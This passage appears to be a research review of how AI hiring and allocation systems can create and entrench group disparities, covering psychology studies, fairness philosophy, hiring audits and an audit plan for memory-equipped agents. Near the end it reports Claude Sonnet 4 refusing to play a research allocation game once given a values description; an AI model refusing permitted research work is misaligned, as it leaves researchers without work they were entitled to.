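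The theory is hard to test on people who benefit from a system, since self-interest would also lead them to defend it. *The System Justification Conundrum* explains that researchers therefore study disadvantaged groups, whose interests conflict with the system. If these groups still defend it, simple self-interest can't be the reason.

Few studies have directly tested whether disadvantaged people use stereotypes about their own group to explain its status. *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?* (Degner, Floether and Essien, 2021) found only three earlier experiments, all with university students. The students read false figures showing that graduates of their university did better or worse in life than graduates of a rival. Those at Yale also wrote down why they thought the gap with Stanford existed. Students who had read that Yale was behind explained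 the invented gap by describing Stanford's students more favourably than their own.

Degner and colleagues then put a similar question to 819 Americans who were gay or lesbian, Black, overweight, or aged 60 to 75. These participants rarely attributed their group's status to its supposed traits and often blamed stigma or the way society works. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is the opposite of what system justification theory predicts. The answers are also hard to dismiss as politeness, because the theory's supporters had recommended open questions like this one to get past socially acceptable replies.

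Both results may be right. Most Black Americans know a good deal about discrimination and can cite it as a cause, whereas the Yale students had no similar reason to suspect unfair treatment. A disparity that arises by chance in a hiring system might resemble the Yale case, because the groups may have no history of mistreatment and the lucky early hires are recorded in a log that nobody reads. People disadvantaged by a new disparity could then find it harder to challenge than the victims of an old one, though nobody has tested this.

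In *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) agree that disadvantaged people sometimes justify the system but deny that this requires a special motive. For example, someone might defend a country's institutions out of pride in being a citizen. The disagreement matters for the feedback loop because people with a motive to defend a disparity would resist evidence that it arose by chance, while people who had merely explained it too hastily might accept a better explanation.

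### Explaining a pattern by what things are like

*The Inherence Heuristic in Explanation May Be at the Root of Several Social Psychological Phenomena*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, traces the Mona Lisa's fame to its theft by a museum employee and the two-year saga that followed. After that, people referred to the painting because it was famous, and it stayed famous because they referred to it. Yet most people would explain its fame by something in the painting, such as the smile. Similarly, when an employer hires a lucky Tufa and then keeps hiring Tufas, an accident starts a loop, and people later credit the result to the Tufas' merits.

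According to the inherence heuristic, a theory that Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon published in 2014, people who wonder why a pattern exists most easily recall facts about the things in it, such as how they look or what they can do. They assemble these facts into a sensible story and stop as soon as it satisfies them, so they often leave out history and outside circumstances, which take longer to recall. The theory applies to how people explain customs, historical events and features of language, as well as to how they read character from behaviour. *The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* replicated earlier evidence that preschoolers use traits such as intelligence to explain why some classmates do better than others, and overlook factors such as family background.

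In 2016, Tworek and Cimpian connected this habit to the way people infer what ought to be from what is. People might naturally say that they give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, which also makes roses seem the right thing to give. But the custom exists mostly because sellers needed a flower that they could import in bulk from warmer countries in February, and that doesn't show that anyone should give roses. Similarly, the arrangement seems right if Tufas are doctors because of their gifts, but not if they are doctors because one of them was hired first.

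Hussak (2015), in *An early-emerging explanatory heuristic underlies the tendency to defend the status quo*, applied the theory to social inequality. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Hussak and Cimpian found that adults and children overwhelmingly explained disparities by people's characteristics rather than their circumstances, though individuals differed enormously. Hussak said that such explanations aren't necessarily wrong, but people who rely on them too much may overestimate how fair society is. When other experiments changed how much adults and children aged four to eight relied on these explanations, the participants' political attitudes changed too. This suggests that the explanations help cause the attitudes and are not only excuses for them.

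If a hasty explanation is the problem, telling people the real cause should help. Leshin and Rhodes (2023), in *Structural explanations for inequality*, tested this with 206 children aged five to ten. Some children heard that the high-status group had created the structures that made the groups unequal. Others heard that a neutral third party had created them, or heard a control explanation. Children who heard the first explanation showed less bias, thought the hierarchy less fair and gave more resources to the low-status group than children in either other condition.

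If adults reason the same way, blaming an algorithm for a disparity may do little to change how they see the low-status group. The algorithm is somewhat like the neutral third party, because a truthful account of a lopsided run in Toma City would be that a program with no stake in the result kept repeating its early successes. However, Leshin and Rhodes note that adults respond better than children to explanations about social structures. *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities* (2021) also reported more encouraging results for children, who came to see a low-status group as disadvantaged instead of inferior when an adult pointed out causes outside the group.

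### When an algorithm made the decision

People seem more willing to accept an unequal outcome if an algorithm produced it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people were less likely to see bias in decisions with racial or gender disparities when an algorithm had made them than when a person had. Participants believed that an algorithm applies its rules regardless of who someone is. This impression, which members of stigmatised groups shared, made people more likely to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory outcome.

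A gap in hiring could come from prejudice, from a real difference in ability between the groups, or from a system repeating its own early choices. Someone who is sure that software can't be prejudiced, and who overlooks the effect of those early choices, may conclude that Wekis really are worse.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli studied whether people notice bias. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react once they know about it. Participants read about AeonTech, an imaginary technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening stage gave women lower ratings than men. Some read that a self-learning algorithm had done the screening, and others that a human resources specialist had. The table gives participants' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect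 size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| What participants rated | People analysed | Algorithm | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated against women | 230 | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| The screener was objective | 230 | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| The screener acted from prejudice | 230 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| The participant's own moral outrage | 770 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

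People who read about the algorithm were less angry, but their average of 61 out of 100 is still a good deal of anger. The difference was smaller in the largest and most representative sample, 1,503 people in the UK, where d was 0.26. With a difference of that size, a random person who read about the human would be angrier than a random person who read about the algorithm about 57 per cent of the time. Four smaller replications, covering discrimination by race, age and gender, found d values from 0.34 to 0.80.

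The difference in outrage wasn't statistically significant among the first 240 participants (p = 0.098), so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to add more, for a total of about 800. Adding participants after a result narrowly misses significance raises the risk of a false positive, but the final difference is much too large for that to explain, and the replications found it too.

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged because they find it hard to believe that a program is motivated by a dislike of women. Ratings of prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. But in the 770-person study, participants rated the screener's sexism just before they rated their own anger, which may have strengthened the link. Elsewhere in the eight studies, people were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. They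 also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

### Unfair but unbiased

Other research seems to contradict these findings by showing that people often object to algorithmic decisions. Newman and others found in 2020 that people consider algorithmic decisions about staff less fair than those of human managers. Applicants in mock digital interviews have also rated algorithmic selection less fair.

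The most likely explanation is that "fair" can mean being judged as an individual or being judged without favouritism. People think that an algorithm applies its rules without looking at the whole person, which can make them resent it if they want their circumstances considered, but trust it if they fear prejudice. So someone can dislike being judged by software and still assume that its unequal results are free of bias, which is enough to make the disparity seem legitimate.

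In the mock interviews, applicants who had faced discrimination viewed algorithmic decisions more favourably than those who hadn't. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, note that women used to bias from human evaluators may turn to algorithms hoping for a neutral assessment. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, cite earlier findings that even members of legally protected groups sometimes don't respond negatively to an algorithm that discriminates.

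Studies also differ in when they measure people's reactions. A single rating taken after a story about discrimination mixes people's general dislike of hiring by algorithm with their reaction to the discrimination. In one study, Bigman and colleagues therefore measured outrage at the company twice, before and after revealing that its screening had disadvantaged women. They expected people to start out angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that didn't, but they expected the news of discrimination to increase that anger less.

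People who think a disparity is natural may also see attempts to correct it as discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms, which favour marginalised groups, as highly as fair ones. Conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The study traced the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

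### How much of the loop has anyone tested at once?

No experiment has tested whether an AI system's allocations create a new belief about a group that people then use to defend those allocations. Bonezzi and Ostinelli come closest, because they measured both endorsement of stereotypes and willingness to act. But their participants judged disparities between real groups, about whom they already had stereotypes. The results show that an algorithm's reputation for neutrality can strengthen an existing stereotype, but not whether its decisions can create a new one.

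The other studies each cover less of the sequence. Wu and colleagues produced new inequality among invented groups but measured no beliefs. Studies of system justification and inherent explanations measured beliefs and attitudes, but without an AI system. Researchers who showed people a language model's hires and measured their view of each group would also have to ask them whether the allocation was fair and whether they would change it. To find out whether people's beliefs about the groups make the allocation seem fair to them, researchers would also have to correct those beliefs for some participants and see whether those participants then judged the same allocation less fair.

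### Is accuracy a good enough defence?

Suppose the stereotype has come true because Wekis expected employers to reject them and so trained less. A manager who relies on the stereotype can now say that the software's predictions are correct. Philosophers disagree about whether that is an adequate defence.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways injustice can affect data. It can make the data wrong, as when sexist managers give good employees bad reviews. It can also shape the facts that accurate data record, as when an underfunded school leaves its pupils with fewer skills. Hellman points out that better data fixes only the first problem.

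Hellman argues that we have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by making its harm worse and taking the injustice, or its immediate effects, as the reason for doing so. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and such victims are more likely to die. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. The employer didn't underfund the school, but it chose the hiring criteria and can't ignore the earlier injustice. Other considerations can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice, and in hiring it may help only candidates who fall slightly short of their competitors.

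On the opposing view, a decision-maker owes people only a relevant criterion, accurately applied. An example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lends this some support. Everyone has a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose chance is above 50 per cent. Suppose the chance is 60 per cent for everyone in one room and 40 per cent for everyone in another. The algorithm predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second, and is wrong for 40 per cent of the people in each. All the people it wrongly labels "heads" are in the first room, so it fails common tests that compare types of error between groups. Yet it used the only relevant fact about each person and made the best possible prediction, so it is hard to say whom it treated unfairly. Hedden concludes only that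 most statistical tests of fairness aren't necessary for fairness, which is a narrower claim than the opposing view makes.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes the best case that an accurate decision-maker isn't implicated in earlier wrongs. In one example, a state refuses early release to prisoners whose personality test shows a tendency to violence. One prisoner has that tendency because someone abused him as a child. The state isn't using the abuse against him, because the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for his situation.

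Eidelson suggests that Amy's case troubles us for other reasons, namely that the insurer seems to treat her abuse as acceptable and adds to the burdens of someone already badly off. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen also questions whether Hellman's duty is the right explanation for such intuitions. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that some of the duty's appeal comes from a related but distinct duty of proportionality.

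### When the decision-maker helped cause the gap

If an employer underestimates Wekis only because it has never hired any, its prediction is wrong, and the employer cannot defend it on the accuracy view unless ignorance it caused itself counts as an excuse. The case is harder when Wekis really have trained less, partly because of how this employer hired in the past.

The accuracy view is much weaker here. Hedden's example leaves out how the coins became biased, but this employer has, in effect, helped to bias them. Someone other than the state abused Eidelson's prisoner. If the abuse had happened in a state children's home, the state could hardly dismiss the cause as irrelevant. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, an earlier article by Hellman, cites a similar real case. In 1969, a US appeals court barred a paper company from using a seniority system that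 kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court reasoned that an employer is still discriminating if its system necessarily carries past discrimination forward, except where safety and efficiency require it.

A defender of accuracy could reply that the employer owes Wekis repair, such as free training, but not a job that they can't yet do. A hospital shouldn't make patients suffer for its past mistakes. This is a good reply if the damage is finished, but the next generation of Wekis learns from each new round of rejections that training won't get them hired. The hiring rule is therefore still helping to create the lack of skills that it relies on. A single employer's responsibility for this depends on its share of the market.

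Hellman's principle is hard to apply to this case for a different reason. It requires an earlier injustice, and in Toma City the first Tufa simply got lucky. Hellman limits her argument to injustice, as distinct from misfortune (harm that doesn't result from a wrong), though she is open to extending it. One could argue that the employer wronged the Wekis later, by never checking whether it had misjudged them, but that claim needs its own argument.

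Eidelson's alternative avoids the difficulty because it is based on consequences instead of causes. He objects to what he calls patterned inequality, in which disadvantage is correlated with a socially important trait such as race or gender. The pattern feeds stereotypes, concentrates hardship and limits the opportunities of the next generation. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the pattern by selecting the people who would perform best. Real predictors tend to make it worse, because the best candidates from a disadvantaged group often have less in common with other top performers and so look less promising.

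Eidelson says the case for reducing such a pattern would be just as strong if it had come about innocently. His account therefore fits better than Hellman's when a disparity began with a few lucky hires, at least once the groups matter socially. His argument also depends on whether a remedy works. If easier lending left many borrowers worse off, as it can in Liu and colleagues' model, his argument could favour stricter rules, even though they produce a larger disparity in loans.

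## Telling inherited bias from bias produced by decisions

An employer's obligations to the people it disadvantages may depend on whether it helped to cause the gap between groups, but measuring the gap once doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a hiring agent has worked at a hospital for a year and now recommends 60 per cent of Tufa applicants for medical posts and 40 per cent of Wekis with similar CVs. It may have had this 20-point preference on its first day, or acquired all of it from a run of Tufa hires who happened to do well. It could also have started at 5 points and added 15, or started at 30 and lost 10 as results came in.

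The two sources can also interact, and then their contributions can't be separated exactly. A slight initial preference for Tufas might lead the agent to give a Tufa the first job, and the agent's own record might then widen the gap. If the agent had started with no preference, its record could have produced an equally large gap in favour of Aimas, but the preference alone would have produced only a slight gap.

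Alternatively, Tufas may really perform better, and the agent may have learned this from results. The table shows, for each explanation, what an auditor would expect to find if it alone were true.

| Test | Inherited bias | Decision-produced bias | Real difference, learned from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first decisions with later ones | Gap from the start | Gap appears later | Gap appears later |
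| Switch off the memory | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |
| Use invented groups of equal ability | No gap | Gap appears | No gap |
| Repeat the whole run | Same group favoured | Favoured group varies | Same group favoured |
| Select some applicants at random | Groups perform equally | Groups perform equally | Groups perform differently |

### How each test can mislead

Unlike a human employer, software can be restored to its original state and asked for a first decision thousands of times. Detecting small preferences requires samples that large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap, an auditor needs about 100 applicants from each group, but a 5-point gap takes about 1,600. Live records rarely contain enough early decisions. Later decisions may also differ because the hospital has advertised in new places or the vendor has updated the model, so the auditor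 should run the same test applications through the early and late versions. First decisions that show no preference don't rule out inherited bias. In the naming game, Llama had no initial preference between two letters but reacted differently to failures with each.

To test the memory's effect, an auditor can give the same applications to two copies of the agent, one with its memory and one without. But the memory may also hold useful instructions from managers, and removing them could change the gap. An inherited habit of forgiving Tufa failures would also have no effect without a record of failures, so the auditor would mistake it for bias produced by decisions.

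It is more informative to keep the memory and swap the words "Tufa" and "Weki" throughout. An agent that is following its records will now favour Wekis, while one with a fixed association will still favour Tufas. If the two influences simply add up, the gap is I + D with the original memory and I − D with the swapped one, where I is the agent's built-in preference and D is the effect of the records. Therefore

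I = (original gap + swapped gap)/2

D = (original gap − swapped gap)/2

D measures how much the records affect the agent's choices now. It doesn't show how the records became lopsided, and an inherited preference may have contributed to that. The swap also has to include indirect clues, such as the name of a village school.

Nobody can edit a retrained model this way, because training has blended the records into its weights. The auditor can compare it with the previous version, but any retraining changes a model, so a fair comparison also needs another copy retrained on a similar amount of data from another source, such as the human biographies that Proskurina and colleagues used as a control.

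Wu and colleagues used invented groups to remove most inherited stereotypes. Tests with invented groups show what a system can do, but not what it did to real applicants. A model could treat the invented Tufas and Wekis evenly and still mark down disabled people.

Repeating the run shows whether the same group always wins, which is the idea behind GASI, the measure in the hiring game. With four groups and no initial preference, the same group would win three runs out of three about 6 per cent of the time, and five out of five about 0.4 per cent of the time. Each run needs fresh random results, because replaying the same lucky Tufa hire could produce the same winner every time. A deployed agent has only one history, but a vendor that supplies the same agent to twenty hospitals can compare all twenty histories. If all twenty copies favour Tufas, the bias is probably inherited, unless the hospitals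 share records or their applicants really differ.

Random selection is the only one of these tests that produces results for people the agent would not have chosen. Sarah Bana, who studies hiring software, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through screening and see how they do. If the randomly chosen Wekis do as well as the Tufas, the agent's preference has no basis in performance, but it could still be either inherited or produced by decisions. If they do worse, the stereotype may have become true because it discouraged Wekis from training.

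### What one-off audits find

Most published audits measure only decisions without a history. They adapt the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names and count the replies.

The largest comparison of models so far is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, which covered 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. The researchers generated 100 candidates for each occupation from public labour data and made eight versions of each résumé, each stating a different combination of gender, race and disability. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, with the order randomised. The researchers compared the results for the 20 aligned models with a summary of 169 experiments on human employers.

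| Difference in selection, other things equal | Human employers | Aligned language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates compared with White | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled candidates compared with non-disabled | −41% | −6% |

The model figures sound larger than they are. An advantage of 13 per cent means that the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100 when a man and a woman are equally qualified. The comparison with people is also rough, because human employers judged separate applications instead of choosing between two. The human figure for race varies a lot between studies, so the direction of the racial difference is better established than its size. A large experiment on American companies by Kline, Rose and Walters found a penalty of only about 9 per cent.

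To find where the bias came from, the researchers compared ten models before and after alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. But it also increased the weight on each qualification, which had barely affected the models' decisions before, by 235 to 352 per cent, so much of the increase in bias comes from the models becoming more decisive overall. Relative to qualifications, the gender and race effects grew by between a tenth and a half, and the disability penalty shrank.

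Alignment data may be one reason for the difference between groups. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34 per cent less common than equivalent content for gender and 40 per cent less common than for race. These biases are inherited, whatever the reason for the difference.

### The opposite racial pattern

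Earlier audits often found a preference for White candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Wilson and Caliskan in which software for matching résumés to jobs favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons. It also describes a 2025 audit by An and others, using over 360,000 résumés, in which leading language models scored Black men lower but Black women higher.

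Hiring bias may have changed in newer models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names, and then to no significant difference in GPT-5.4-mini.

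That trend depends on a single model from 2023. The 2025 audit included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, so a model's age can't explain everything. The task also matters, because scoring a résumé, searching a set of résumés and answering yes or no are different decisions. Gao and colleagues combined men and women in their racial comparison, which could hide a pattern that harms Black men and helps Black women.

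Evidence also conflicts on how far alignment is responsible. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that includes alignment. Callbacks shifted towards Black applicants by about 1.5 percentage points, but two models accounted for nearly all of this. The shift against older applicants averaged 3.6 points and was more consistent, appearing in eight of the ten models. The 29-model study didn't vary age, so it couldn't have found this.

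The gender bias a model shows also depends on the decision it is asked to make. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for him. An auditor who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may reverse the direction of the bias.

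Some measured gaps between groups may have little to do with group membership. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and a preference for one position in the list affected results as much as demographics did. Randomising the order, or showing each pair in both orders, prevents a preference for the first candidate from being mistaken for a preference for a group.

### Passing the test but keeping the association

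Direct questions can miss a bias that a model has already learned. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which did very well on standard bias tests. When BBQ questions gave too little information to answer, for example, it correctly declined to choose between the people described 98 per cent of the time.

They then adapted the implicit association test for people. A model received a list of words and had to write one of two names or group labels beside each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and half of the words concern weddings and half concern offices. The score is

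share of Julia's words about weddings + share of Ben's words about offices − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

In a second test, models made decisions, such as which of two people should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, both in word associations and in decisions. For GPT-4, raising the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent.

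GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered a yes-or-no question about one person than when it had to divide two roles between two people. An audit that tests applicants one at a time could therefore miss a preference that appears when the model chooses between them.

The link between associations and decisions may be weaker in practice, because the researchers designed each decision to match a word test, and GPT-4 completed both in the same prompt. A model also needs some knowledge of stereotypes to recognise them in text, so a score above 0 isn't always a fault. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the later hiring audits show that the direction of a bias can change. The result still shows that a model can do well on one test for inherited bias and badly on another.

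### Why these audits miss bias that builds up

Each choice in these audits is independent of the others, as in BBQ, so no new bias can build up during the test. In the 29-model study, each of the 70,800 comparisons per model was in effect a first decision. More comparisons would make the estimate of the starting bias more precise, but they wouldn't measure any bias that develops later.

An agent could therefore pass such an audit and still start sorting people later, as models with good BBQ scores did in the hiring game. An agent that failed could also improve if good results from a group it had underrated changed its choices. An auditor can detect these changes only by letting the agent make a series of decisions, showing it the results and testing it again.

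### Four million real applications

The audits so far used made-up applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on a working system's decisions about real people. The system's vendor, pymetrics, screened 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pymetrics' software assesses applicants using online games instead of résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends about 58 per cent of applicants for the average position. Employers make the final choice, but applicants without a recommendation are unlikely to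 get any further.

US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign, called adverse impact, if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues checked each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

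| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts include a correction for testing so many positions. Without it, the shares of positions rise to 17.6 and 8.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the disparities.

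Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling results across jobs can hide bias. If software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the pooled figures. The published figures point more to dilution than to cancelling, since only 4 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Large gaps in a minority of positions were hidden by averaging them with small gaps in many others. The Stanford piece also describes the 26 and 15 per cent as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

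Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the findings. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. The new pooled figures agree with that analysis, so the dispute is about whether pooling is the right method.

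### Rejection by similar systems

When many employers use the same or similar software, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture, one person can be rejected everywhere for the same reason. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, the software rejected 10 per cent from all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42 per cent, about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten, the software rejected 4 per cent from all ten, compared with roughly one in 6,000 by the same calculation. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4 per cent is about 20 people. The figure for four positions, at around 3,600 people, is much more reliable.

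Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models, so some applicants got the same score twice. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at every pymetrics client they applied to in that period.

To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation included only positions connected by shared applicants, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

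For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the 83,000 applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 companies. The share of those applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence against monoculture than it seems, because Kline and colleagues had designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would agree about some of them. The pymetrics data include no outside measure of ability, so they can't show how much of the repeated rejection was a shared mistake.

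Language models raise the same problem. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of ten models would usually choose a competitor. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mostly because it made the models' assessments of qualifications more alike. Shared bias also affected who was excluded, and the rate was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that an applicant rejected by one firm may still be accepted by another that uses the same algorithm, because each firm ranks a different pool of candidates. It considers exclusion a more serious worry if monoculture makes it more likely for people of a particular race or gender.

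### Do the pymetrics data show a loop?

A fixed model that gives a person the same score each time can reject them repeatedly without a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, pymetrics' recommendations would change who works at a company, and the company's next model would be trained on those employees. This is possible because pymetrics trains its models on current staff, but the data stop at the recommendation and don't include whom employers hired, how those people performed, or whether later models were trained on them.

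Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* that they don't know what is causing the racial gaps. In the interview with Smith, Bana, another of the researchers, guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race and noted that the workforces used for training probably weren't very diverse, but said that the study contains no causal evidence. If the training workforces caused the gaps, the models inherited a bias that earlier hiring decisions may have produced.

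### An audit plan for an agent with a memory

The hospital's agent is easier to study if someone keeps the right records from the first day. An agent's memory is a store of notes that it writes and rereads. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), deployed agents may keep this memory in a file that persists between sessions and include its contents in their instructions. An auditor can therefore copy, empty or edit the memory, but only if the hospital has saved the following.

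| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions at each decision | Restoring the agent to its first day |
| A dated copy of the memory before and after each change | Comparing, emptying and swapping memories |
| Every application, including rejected ones, in the order the agent received them | Measuring selection rates and order effects |
| The agent's recommendation and the manager's final decision | Separating the agent's choices from the manager's |
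| Each hire's results, with the date and the person who judged them | Checking what the agent learned, and from whom |
| Which applicants were chosen at random, and with what probability | Estimating how passed-over applicants would have done |
| Applicants' groups, stored where the agent can't read them | Comparing groups |

The auditor prepares 2,500 pairs of applications that are identical except for the village and gives them to three copies of the agent. Suppose the results are as follows.

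| Copy of the agent | Tufa rate minus Weki rate |
|---|---|
| Original version, empty memory | +4 points |
| Current version, current memory | +20 points |
| Current version, villages swapped in the memory | −12 points |

By the formulas above, the built-in preference is (20 − 12)/2 = 4 points and the effect of the memory is (20 + 12)/2 = 16 points. The first copy also showed a 4-point gap, so the two estimates of the built-in preference agree. If they hadn't, the auditor would suspect a model update or an inherited bias that depends on the agent's history.

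Next, the auditor runs 20 fresh copies through a simulated year in which the villages are equally good and the results are random. Say Tufas finish ahead in 13 runs and Wekis in 7. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the small head start doesn't reliably determine the winner. Luck probably explains much of the hospital's preference for Tufas.

Finally, the hospital fills some posts by drawing at random from qualified applicants. If 81 of 100 Tufas and 79 of 100 Wekis succeed, the observed difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A 20-point difference in ability is then very unlikely, but a 10-point difference is still possible. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,400 hires from each village.

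## Ways to interrupt the loop and their costs

When the hospital fills some posts by drawing at random from qualified applicants, its hiring agent gets results that its own choices would never have produced, so the audit is also a remedy. Researchers have tested several cheaper remedies, and nearly all of them act on the first step, the choice of whom to hire.

### Randomness, extra information and appeals to fairness

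Wu and colleagues began with settings that any developer can change. Asking a model to reason before it answered lowered the stratification index for most frontier models, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did no better. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant improvement. Qwen did improve, but its index of 0.91 was still above the human score of 0.84. (Claude's temperature doesn't go above 1. The other models could do this test only with direct answers, because at high temperatures their written reasoning turned to gibberish after seven to ten rounds.)

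Temperature may do so little because extra randomness matters only when the options were already close in probability. If a model at temperature 1 favours a Tufa over a Weki by 1,000 to 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduces the odds to 1,000^(1/1.5), or 100 to 1, and the model still picks the Tufa almost every time.

Information about individuals helped more. In the refugee version of the game, the index started at about 1.13. Adding each person's age lowered it by 0.43 on average, adding education by 0.59, and adding both by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape also helped, though less, lowering it by 0.25 and 0.44 separately and by 0.42 together. It is surprising that a tattoo helped, but a likely reason is that any extra detail gives a model something other than ethnicity to associate with a successful placement.

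That would also mean some of the sorting shifted to other traits instead of disappearing. The index counts only sorting by ethnicity, so a model's score would improve if it stopped sending the Udi to the north and started sending everyone without a school certificate there. Wu and colleagues don't report how the models sorted people by age or education.

Wu and colleagues also tried three appeals to fairness. They told the model to "try to be fair", described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, or said that the residents of Toma City share a norm of valuing diversity. These appeals sometimes reduced sorting, but much less than the diversity bonus they tried next. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the description of its values. The weak effect isn't surprising, because the word "fair" doesn't specify how a consultant should choose. A model that has come to expect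 more of Tufa doctors could still treat hiring the candidate with the best prospects as fair.

### Paying for variety

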